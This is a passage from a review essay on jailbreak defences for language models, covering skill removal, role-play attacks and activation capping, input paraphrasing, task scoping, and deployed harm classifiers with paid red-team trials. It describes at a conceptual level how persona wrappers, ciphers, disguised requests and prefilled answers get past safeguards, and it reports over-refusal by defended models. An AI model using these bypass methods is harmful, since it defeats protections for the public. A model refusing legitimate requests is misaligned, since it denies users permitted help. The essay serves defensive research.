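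Fewer studies have removed ordinary skills. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes suppressing Korean or arithmetic in a model, then training a new model from scratch to copy the suppressed one. The new model is meant to behave the same way without inheriting any hidden remains of the skill. In these experiments, training the copy took as many steps as training the original, so a developer would have to pay for a second long training run.

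### Delay, cost or barrier

How long removal lasts depends on what the attacker can change. Someone who has the weights of an open model can retrain it, so removal gives at most a delay. For a code such as Base64, the delay is probably short, because relearning depends heavily on having the right examples and a short program can generate any amount of practice text. Good training material on a dangerous subject may be scarce. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models recovered forgotten material much better from the original examples than from indirect substitutes, and in *Beyond Forgetting*, training on unrelated material did not restore the lost knowledge.

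Teaching a model a new code is also cheap through a company's fine-tuning service. Li and colleagues spent about $300 teaching GPT-4.1 mini a code it could not read at all before. That price might deter a curious user, but not a determined attacker. The company can inspect the training data and test the finished model before allowing its use, but it can't do this once it has published the weights.

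Removal is most useful against people who can only send prompts. They cannot restore the missing weights, and a weak model may be unable to learn a code from examples. But the models people most want to use, such as Gemini 3 Flash, are also the best at learning from a prompt. Nobody in these studies tested whether a capable model that had lost Base64 could relearn it from a prompt. Even if it could not, an attacker could teach it a different code, since there are too many possible codes to remove one by one.

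Removing dangerous knowledge is probably more worthwhile than removing the ability to use Base64. An attacker who teaches the model a new code still gets no useful answer if the model doesn't know the subject, and most users will never miss instructions for making a weapon. Removing Base64 leaves that knowledge in place and takes away an ability that programmers use.

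## Role-play: experiments on holding a model to its default character

Removing the ability to role-play from a model's weights would probably be harder than removing the ability to use a code, because the helpful assistant is also a character. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers. Later training teaches it to answer as one of them, a polite and harmless AI assistant. Some researchers have therefore tried a more limited defence, which lets the model play other characters but stops it from moving too far from the default one.

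### Why playing a character weakens refusal

Wei and colleagues attributed role-play jailbreaks to a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for the effects of role-play inside four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They wrote four role-play wrappers, each surrounding a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions on how to answer. For each harmful request, they also wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format.

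Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4% on average. Part of the drop may have another cause, because for three of the four models, the plain requests came with a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant and the role-play requests did not. The fourth model, Gemma, never received that instruction, and its refusals also fell sharply.

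The researchers then compared the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests. They used the average difference between the two as an internal sign of harm, and measured how much of it remained when they added role-play (1 means all of it, 0 means none). In one set of tests where role-play had overcome a refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the point where the model was about to start its answer. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at that point. The models apparently still represented the request as harmful, but this had less influence on what they did next.

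Adding the lost difference back to the models' activations just before the answer raised refusals to 100% in the best settings, and removing it from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated these edits from the same requests they tested them on, so the effects would probably be smaller on new requests.

This result is more hopeful for defenders than the one for newly taught codes, which make harm harder to detect in the activations. In role-play, a detector that reads the activations at the request might still pick up the harm, in which case the developer would not have to restrict role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues did not build such a detector.

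They also found that the persona mattered less than the rest of the wrapper. Adding the scenario to the answering instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. A defence that targets only the persona may therefore miss much of what makes these attacks work.

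Restoring refusal can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On held-out requests, an edit designed to cancel the scenario's effect raised refusals of harmful requests by 59.2 points in Llama and 74.6 in Gemma, but it raised refusals of their harmless counterparts by 33.5 and 87.4 points. In Gemma, the edit seems to have narrowed the harm gap.

Strengthening refusal without changing the persona is also unreliable. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that this roughly halved the success rate of persona attacks on one model, though some of the model's answers opened with a disclaimer and then complied. On Mistral 7B, it raised the attacks' success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. In another experiment, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both.

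### Finding the default character

To hold a model to its default character, a developer first has to find that character in the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five role instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. Another model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not.

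For each character, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words of its answers. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. They then subtracted the average for the role-playing characters from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*. Evaluators, consultants and analysts lie near the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits lie near the other. The direction in which the characters varied most was quite similar to the axis, which suggests that the axis reflects a real division in how the models represent characters.

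The axis matters for safety because persona jailbreaks work well on these models. Given 1,100 prompts that combined a persona with a harmful question, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the questions. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusing.

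However, a character can be far from the assistant without being harmful. The researchers assigned Qwen a character in the first message and made a harmful request in the second. The further the character was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Any limit on distance will therefore also restrict harmless characters.

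### How activation capping works

Pushing every answer towards the assistant risks making the model less capable, as Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, points out in its summary of the study. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which changes the activations only when they fall too far from the assistant's end. The rule for each layer is:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

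Here h is the list of activations at that layer, and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. The projection ⟨h,v⟩ measures how far h extends along the axis. τ is the lowest projection the rule allows, even though it is called a cap.

Suppose the projection ⟨h,v⟩ is 3 and the cap τ is 5. Then ⟨h,v⟩ − τ is −2, and the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2. The rule subtracts −2v, which adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection were 7, the difference would be 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 would be 0, and nothing would change. The rule changes h only along the axis v. With two activations and v = (1, 0), it would change h = (3, 4) to (5, 4).

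Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and caps on Qwen and Llama. The best ones set the cap near the average projection of ordinary assistant answers and applied it at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary gives the figure as roughly 50%. The models lost no performance overall on the benchmarks IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (school maths) and EQ-Bench (emotional understanding).

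If 65% to 89% of attacks worked before, a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% working. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same tests on which they report the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They did not test attackers who knew about the cap and adapted to it.

In one of their examples, they told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Without the cap, it gave unethical advice in character. With the cap, as a developer would hope, it still took on the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused when the user asked for something harmful.

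A cap set in English may not suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) calculated the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using machine-translated prompts. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's ordinary answers were on average below the English cap. The cap would therefore alter the model's activations even when nobody had asked it to play a character, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure whether this makes the answers worse.

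In a test on a well-known role-play jailbreak in nine languages, a constant push towards the assistant reduced the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. At that strength, an axis calculated in English worked about as well as one calculated in the language of the request. Developers may therefore be able to reuse the English axis, but they would need a separate cap for each language.

### The cost to role-play and fiction

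None of the four benchmarks tests role-play or fiction writing, the abilities that capping is most likely to damage. The axis is defined as the difference between the assistant and a model playing other characters. Lu and colleagues found that the end furthest from the assistant is associated with traits such as "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive", which a writer might want in a villain. Requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the assistant, although most conversations about writing stayed close to it.

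Other studies give indirect reasons to expect that holding a model to its default character would harm its role-play. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, describes an assistant-related pattern of activity in the model underlying GPT-4o. Strengthening this pattern produced answers that another model described as "clear, neutral, practical advice", and weakening it produced "creative, abstract, and whimsical" ones.

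In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that a small Gemma model kept many of the assistant's internal features when it played a character, but not when it wrote characters in stories. When the researchers strengthened some of these features, the model described how it would play a character instead of playing it. Capping might therefore harm fiction more than conversation in character, but the researchers did not test capping.

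Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much capping worsens role-play or fiction. Yoo and colleagues measured harmful answers, and *Social Priors* (2026) applied the released cap to versions of Qwen 3 32B to study trust and beliefs. Neither tested how well a capped model plays a character.

The closest evidence comes from models without a cap. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading models to play 800 characters in scenes from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model deducted points for inconsistencies with the character's personality. The average score was 3.21 for the most virtuous characters, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. The difference of 0.59 between the most virtuous characters and the villains is slightly more than the penalty for one additional minor inconsistency.

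The models had particular trouble playing manipulative and deceitful characters, and often made them crudely aggressive instead. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and report that heavily safety-trained models did especially badly. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after safety training. Villains may also be harder to play for other reasons, such as having to hide their intentions from other characters.

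Many people would notice this kind of loss. In Kieserman and colleagues' study of Character.AI, 63% of the most popular characters had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, and 39% included someone from an existing game, show or other work. Violence featured in 22%, and 8% involved the mafia or other organised crime. A model that can play only kind and sensible people would be poorly suited to many of these characters.

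In the Reddit posts in the study, people also described using the characters to get past writer's block or to continue unfinished fan fiction. One user rehearsed situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, and described this as an important part of recovery. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, quotes a user whose plot had grown to the length of three books.

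Kieserman and colleagues also recorded complaints about the platform's existing filters, which sometimes cut off a reply in the middle of a scene. Users widely believed that filtering had made the characters duller, and one said that a once adventurous character had become passive and forgetful. These are users' impressions, and other changes to the model could explain them. But a test of maths or general knowledge would miss damage of this kind.

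*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) presents a method for making models play immoral characters more faithfully, but warns that a malicious user could exploit such characters more easily.

### Training a safe character into the model

A developer can also change the default character. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, had a large model invent a fictional person who was honest, kind and competent at almost any task. Answering as this person, the same model then responded to 609 questions from two personality tests and a survey of social values. It also rewrote questions as everyday situations. For example, a question about making friends easily became one about meeting the neighbours after moving house. The researchers added 240 in-character refusals of harmful requests and trained six small models on the combined data.

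For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary conversations and 240 standard refusals of the same requests. The table shows, as percentages, the average success rate of attacks across five tests and the share of XSTest's 250 safe questions that each model fully answered.

| Model | Attacks: no added training | Attacks: standard refusals | Attacks: safe character | Safe questions answered: standard refusals | Safe questions answered: safe character |
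|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.6 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 24.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.6 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 24.0 | 35.6 |
| LRC 4B | 37.2 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat version | 24.1 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, chat version | 7.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 56.8 | 66.4 |

The safe character caused less over-refusal than standard refusals in five of the six models, and in Llama and Gemma it also stopped more attacks. But it still left a lot of over-refusal. With the safe character, Llama fully answered only 54% of the safe questions. Pang and colleagues did not report the original models' scores on this test, explaining that those models already answered most harmless questions. Both kinds of training therefore seem to have made the models less useful.

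Safe-character training had a clearer advantage when the attacker could write the first words of the model's answer. Standard refusal training mainly teaches a model how to begin a refusal, so it gives little protection once the answer has opened with agreement. In that test, attacks on Llama succeeded 42.6% of the time after standard training and 16.5% after safe-character training. But on the chat version of Qwen2.5, safe-character training did worse, with attacks succeeding 28.6% of the time compared with 17.2% after standard training.

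The benefits were smaller for the two chat versions, which had already been through safety training. On one set of jailbreak templates, attacks on the chat version of Qwen3 succeeded 7.2% of the time both before and after safe-character training, compared with 1.3% after standard training. Commercial models already have extensive safety training, so the large gains in models without it are a poor guide to what a company could expect.

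Describing the safe character in a prompt was less effective than training the model to keep it. On LRC 4B, the prompt cut the average success rate of attacks from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training cut it to 18.8%. An attacker can contradict the prompt by telling the model to be someone else.

Pang and colleagues found no overall loss on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Like the benchmarks used for activation capping, these don't test role-play or fiction, so it is unclear whether a model trained to be one honest, kind person can still play a liar convincingly.

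### Limiting the character or refusing role-play

Refusing all role-play would remove the main function of a platform built for it. Even a general assistant can refuse a harmless request because it involves role-play, as Claude v1.3 did in 2023. Refusing might also move the risk elsewhere. Kieserman and colleagues warn that heavy restrictions could send users to less regulated platforms, and they found users trading advice on how to get past the filters.

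Limiting the character suits what people want from fiction better than a blanket refusal does. A crime story needs a convincing poisoner but hardly ever needs instructions that would work. If capping usually has the effect it had on Qwen's information broker, the user keeps the character and loses only the harmful advice. However, one conversation is weak evidence that capping usually works this way.

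Capping also doesn't need a list of forbidden characters, because it responds to where the activations are. It can therefore restrain a persona that nobody has seen before, whereas a filter on role-play has to recognise the request as role-play. But the cap acts on only one direction, and professional roles already lie near the assistant's end of it, so a harmful request in a professional setting might leave the activations above the cap. The scenario and instructions in Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers also did more to produce harmful answers than the persona did, and nobody seems to have tested capping against each part separately.

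Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the cap or retrain the character, so neither is secure there, and the same is true of a removed ability. A company that runs its own model can keep both in place and adjust the cap to the product. A homework helper could use a strict cap with little loss, while a storytelling service could use a looser one and check the answers for harmful instructions.

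For a general assistant, capping looks better than refusing all role-play, because it stopped more than half of the successful persona attacks without measurable harm to ordinary tasks. The case is much weaker for a service that sells fiction, because the effect of capping on the quality of its stories is still unknown. The cap and the test of 800 characters are both available, so a developer could run that test with the cap on and off, and use matched harmful and harmless role-play requests to measure the harm gap.

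## Benchmark studies of rewritten inputs and task-only models

Activation capping limits only role-play, and refusing inputs in a code or script works only for the ones a developer has thought of. Two broader restrictions don't require developers to anticipate each code or script. One rewrites every input to try to disrupt anything hidden in it. The other gives the model a task and has it refuse everything else.

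### Early filters and rewriting

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests simple defences against attacks that add a nonsense string, found by automated search, to a harmful request.

Their first defence was a filter based on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and nonsense scores high. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in their test set, so the filter flagged only text stranger than those requests. It let through at most 1% of the attacks on any of five small models, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time let through none. But the two versions also flagged about 6% and 9% of ordinary requests, and the ten-token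 version flagged 16% with one of the models. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to reject outright and suggested passing flagged requests to another defence.

Attackers soon made the perplexity filter obsolete by writing readable prompts. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on six newer kinds of attack and found that it did not reduce their success at all.

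The second defence was paraphrasing, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request before it reached the target model. The success rate of attacks fell from 79% to 5% on the model Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on the model Guanaco. These reduced rates were about the same as for harmful requests without the nonsense. Paraphrasing removed the nonsense but left the harmful request, which the target model still had to refuse. Alpaca complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, and 88% of attacks on it still worked after paraphrasing.

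Paraphrasing requests also made answers to ordinary ones worse, by about 10% on two of the models and 15% on Guanaco. Part of the loss occurred because the paraphraser sometimes answered a request instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

The third defence, *retokenisation*, changes how the model receives the text without changing any characters. A model reads text as tokens, which software builds by merging shorter pieces. If the software skips some merges at random, the model may receive "studying" as "study" and "ing". Skipping 40% of the merges reduced the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised it on a third model, Falcon, from 70% to 78%. Vicuna also complied with 11% of plain harmful requests, up from 6%, perhaps because it had learned to refuse only normally tokenised text. Since the characters stay the same, a Base64 string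 would still be there for the model to decode.

### Requests that depend on exact characters

If a student asks a chatbot to find the spelling mistakes in "We visited the libary on Wensday," a paraphraser might change the sentence to "We went to the library on Wednesday" before the chatbot sees it. The chatbot then replies that there are no mistakes. The student gets a wrong answer instead of a refusal and has no way of knowing why.

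Computer code, quotations, crossword clues and Base64 strings carry the same risk. A paraphraser might drop a Base64 string or copy it wrongly. A more capable paraphraser might decode the string and pass on the plain text, which is in effect decoding a request before judging it.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tried to limit this damage by matching the type of rewriting to the request. Their system makes several altered copies of each request, using seven methods that range from correcting spelling to summarising. The model answers every copy, a judge sorts the answers into refusals and real answers, and the system returns a random answer from the larger group. A small network learns which methods to use, and tends to choose light edits for harmless requests and heavy ones for attacks.

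One of their harmless examples is a request for a review of the film *The Social Network* in English and entirely in lower case. Correcting the spelling left the request almost unchanged. Summarising it kept the requirement for lower case but dropped the one for English. Putting the verbs into the past tense turned "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review".

Ji and colleagues measured such losses with 541 instructions whose requirements a program can check. Vicuna met 46.8% of the requirements without a defence, 29.8% when a second model paraphrased the input, and 18.7% with one version of SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that changes characters at random. With Ji and colleagues' own system, Vicuna met 44.2%, but Llama 2 dropped from 44.7% to 31.1%.

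Their system cut the success of three kinds of attack on Vicuna from 100% to between 2% and 26%. When the attacks could adapt to the defence, 34% of one kind and 42% of another succeeded, compared with 76% and 90% on the undefended model. The system had learned from other examples of two of the three kinds of attack and from the same set of instructions, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. It also must run the model several times for each request.

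### Separate measures of usefulness and over-refusal

Mai and colleagues tested seven defences on seven models, though not in every combination. They measured accuracy with 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and over-refusal with 500 requests that sound harmful. Half of those requests were labelled "controversial", so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. The table gives percentages for two of the models.

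| Defence | Llama 2: correct | Llama 2: refused | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 46 | 77 | 9 |
| Perplexity filter | 31 | 46 | 77 | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | 31 | 60 | 77 | 12 |
| Added safety reminder | 30 | 76 | 82 | 22 |
| Added text, tuned automatically | 2 | 47 | 80 | 6 |
| Added examples of refusals | 3 | 91 | 82 | 13 |

Two defences cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2% and 3%. A model that had only lost its knowledge could still score about 25% by guessing among the four options, so Llama 2 must mostly have stopped giving answers that counted. Mai and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it wasn't in the required format, and found Llama 2 often responded to the examples of refusals instead of the user's request.

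GPT-4 did slightly better with the three defences that add text, possibly because it wrote 34% more reasoning on average. The accuracy of one version of Mistral 7B rose from 18% to 50% after further training meant to remove harmful knowledge, because it had become better at following the format. The accuracy scores therefore partly measure how well a model follows formatting instructions, though this also matters to users who need a particular format.

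SmoothLLM, the only one of the seven that alters the user's words, never lowered a model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. Yet in Ji and colleagues' test, one version lowered Vicuna's score by more than half. The settings may have differed, but the kind of question probably matters more. A multiple-choice question about history is still clear with a few wrong letters, whereas an instruction about exact wording may not be. A general knowledge test can therefore make rewriting appear to have almost no effect on performance.

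A newer comparison shows how much rewriting can protect a model and how it affects responses to safe questions. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. They used nine kinds of jailbreak on 50 harmful requests, making 450 attempts per defence on Llama, and measured over-refusal with XSTest's 250 safe questions. A judge model scored the answers to the safe questions for relevance, quality and helpfulness, and the table combines these scores as "usefulness". All figures are percentages for Llama.

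| Defence | Successful attacks | Safe questions refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 8.0 | 76.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.7 | 33.2 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0 | 10.0 | 66.6 |
| Added safety reminder | 6.4 | 22.0 | 75.3 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1 | 6.4 | 74.6 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing reduced the number of successful attacks from 153 to 3, but it also quadrupled refusals of safe questions, made the answers much less useful and tripled the response time. Prompt Guard, an input filter, stopped every attack by refusing every request. SafeProbing checks for signs of harm while the model writes its answer, without changing the request. It stopped most of the attacks with almost no drawbacks on Llama, but nearly doubled the response time on Qwen.

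Paraphrasing even made both models answer more of XSTest's openly harmful questions, raising the rate from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama and from 3.7% to 10.4% on Qwen. The paraphraser may have replaced alarming words with milder ones, but Mia and colleagues don't examine the cause.

One of the nine attacks used ciphers, and it succeeded on 40% of the requests when Llama had no defence. Paraphrasing reduced this to 2%, but 14 of the other 15 defences reduced it to zero. One of those 14 was the safety reminder, which leaves the coded text intact, so stopping the attack on this model didn't require altering the coded text. A model that reads ciphers better might be harder to protect with a reminder.

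Combining milder defences is another alternative to heavy rewriting. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one combination cut attack success by 94.6% and usefulness by 7.8%. A larger combination cut attack success by 98.2% but also cut usefulness by 14.3%.

### Training a model to do only its task

In theory, a provider can enforce an allowlist by passing only approved templates to the model. Most real products let users write freely and rely on the model to recognise which requests belong to its task. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *scoping* and motivates it with the example of shopping bots that give programming advice.

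They compared several methods on Mistral 7B. The simplest is a *system prompt*, a standing instruction in which the operator lists the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation train the model on examples of permitted and forbidden tasks. A *probe* is a small classifier that accepts or rejects a request based on the model's activations. *Circuit breakers* change the model so that its activations on forbidden tasks no longer resemble the original ones, which makes its answers to those tasks incoherent.

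One experiment permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging whether a review is positive. The forbidden examples in training were mathematics and simple programming. The researchers also tested kinds of forbidden task that were not in the training examples.

| Method | Score on permitted tasks (0 to 1) | Permitted tasks refused (%) | Forbidden tasks refused, kinds seen in training (%) | Forbidden tasks refused, new kinds (%) |
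|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.21 | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7 | 100 | 54 |
| Probe | not measured | 19 | 100 | 91 |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning did best on the permitted tasks, but it refused only 28% of the new kinds of forbidden task. Although the developer wanted an allowlist, the model had learned something closer to a blocklist of mathematics and programming. The probe came closest to an allowlist, though it also refused almost one in five permitted requests.

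Fine-tuning worked considerably better when the examples of forbidden tasks were more varied. When they had little variety, circuit breakers usually worked better than fine-tuning. Most methods needed few examples, sometimes only 128, and could enforce narrow limits, such as allowing a model to summarise news but no other kind of text. However, circuit breakers can make a model produce nonsense. When asked for a letter to a younger self, one model repeated "words words TV" at length. The researchers counted such output as a refusal, but a customer would think the product was malfunctioning.

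Yunis and colleagues also tried several known jailbreaks. Circuit breakers and the probe worked best against them, though no method came close to stopping everything. Forbidden requests in Base64 got past every method, but the model usually replied with a stock phrase such as "Hello world!" or with invalid Base64, neither refusing nor doing the forbidden task. Bin Safi found the same pattern with Arabizi. A model better at Base64 might have given a real answer.

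### Off-topic requests in disguise

Larger models follow a system prompt more reliably. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do. They used 3,351 exam questions as off-topic requests, first unchanged and then reworded by another model to look like part of the assistant's job. The table gives percentages for the tests in English.

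| Model | On-topic requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

By late 2025, the best commercial models could keep to a task quite well with written instructions alone, while others did so only until someone reworded the request. GPT-4o mini refused most disguised requests, but it also refused more than a third of the requests it was supposed to handle. Further rewordings got off-topic programming answers from GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model, so a determined user might succeed even against a model with a high score in the table.

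Answering one disguised request can also make a model more likely to answer later ones. Llama 3.3, acting as an assistant for a personnel department, at first refused 69% of these requests, but only 3% after it had answered one.

Lei and colleagues tried two simple remedies. One added a sentence after the user's request telling the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama 3.3 then refused 85.4% of the disguised requests and still accepted 98.3% of the on-topic ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same sentence raised refusals of disguised requests from 37.3% to 93.8% but lowered acceptance of on-topic requests from 96.7% to 56.6%.

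In the other remedy, the model reduced the request to its shortest form, then answered it. This raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised requests from 63.4% to 74.5% and hardly affected on-topic requests. Rewriting may work better here than for breaking codes, because shortening the request helps show what the user is really asking for.

The exam questions were harmless, so a wrong answer means only that the assistant strayed from its task. A harmful request would also have to get past the model's ordinary safety training.

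### Limiting what a model can reach

A general assistant has no single task, but a developer could in principle set a different limit for each request. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) base this idea on the computer security principle of *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access it needs. They propose restricting the calculations a model can perform on a request, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model refusing.

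Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. Rauba and colleagues rebuild a table W as a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, and use only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + ... + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. Suppose there are two pieces and the input is (2, 5). The first piece triples the first number and ignores the second, which gives (6, 0). The second piece copies only the second number, which gives (0, 5). With g = 2, the output is the sum, (6, 5). With g = 1, the output is (6, 0), and its second number is zero for any input. Setting g back to 2 restores the full calculation, so one copy of the model can serve users with different levels of access.

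Cutting pieces from a finished model ruins it, so the researchers trained the rebuilt model further, both at the full setting and at randomly chosen lower ones.

One test used a model with one billion weights to decide whether the brackets in a string match. Lower settings reduced its accuracy most on hard strings, so it could start each problem at a low setting and move up only when it was uncertain. This method reached accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95% with a lower average setting than one fixed in advance, but it sometimes required running the model more than once.

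Lowering the setting only in selected parts of a Qwen model with half a billion weights could reduce its accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while preserving it in other subjects. In another test, detectors that read the model's activations recovered much less information at low settings, which suggests that the model had lost access to some abilities rather than declining to use them.

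These are very small models, and the experiments did not include jailbreaks or attempts to remove decoding, translation or role-play. Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompting or further training might recover a suppressed ability.

Raising the limit whenever the model is uncertain would also be a poor security rule, because anyone could get more access by asking a harder question. A safer rule would depend on who is asking, for example giving a verified chemist access to more chemistry. The design allows this, but in the experiments the limit depended only on the prompt, so a prompt written in a new code could get past the system just as it gets past a filter.

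### Allowlists and blocklists in practice

These results only partly support the expectation that an allowlist should handle unknown channels better than a blocklist. Fine-tuning meant to produce an allowlist missed most new kinds of forbidden task, and Base64 got past every method Yunis and colleagues tried. The advantage depends on what the system does with text it can't classify. A system that accepts whatever it doesn't recognise as forbidden is a blocklist in practice. A separate check that accepts only requests that clearly match the task would be safer, but it would also reject customers' oddly phrased requests.

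Attackers can also use the permitted task. A translation service has to accept text on any subject, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise a harmful text. A tool that sorts film reviews is much easier to secure, because ordinary software can discard any answer other than "positive" or "negative". An attacker can get less out of a product that needs a smaller range of outputs, even through a method nobody has thought of.

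Narrow products also lose less by refusing. Someone who wants a poem can get one elsewhere if the bank's assistant declines, and the bank can check that its assistant still does its job by testing it on a few dozen typical questions. Nobody can write such a list for a general assistant. Yunis and colleagues' forbidden tasks included everyday requests such as a recipe for lunch. A tool for sorting film reviews should refuse that request, but people use general assistants for such things.

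## Deployed filters: red-team trials and the record of Claude Fable 5

Companies that sell general assistants usually leave the models' abilities in place and use classifiers to detect harm. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of such filters, including trials in which it paid people to attack them. In June 2026 it released the model Claude Fable 5 behind filters it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests.

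An *input classifier* reads the request before the model answers. An *output classifier* reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, so the system can cut it off partway. An *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the request. Each scores how harmful the text seems, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives a question about oven cleaner a score of 0.05, a medical student's question about how nerve agents affect the body 0.4, and a disguised request for help making one 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 misses the harmful request, a threshold of 0.5 blocks only that request, and a threshold of 0.3 blocks the student too. With millions of requests, the scores of harmful and harmless ones overlap, so every threshold produces some mistakes. Lowering the threshold misses fewer harmful requests but produces more false positives,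 and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake.

### The 2025 trial

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained input and output classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects included buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones included school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A model without safety training wrote example requests and answers on each subject. The researchers then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

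Including the list of permitted subjects in the training made the classifiers more useful and also improved their resistance to attack by more than 40%. The list probably helped them recognise harmless requests, so the researchers could set a stricter threshold without blocking more of them.

To test an early version, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would be far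 too much for a product.

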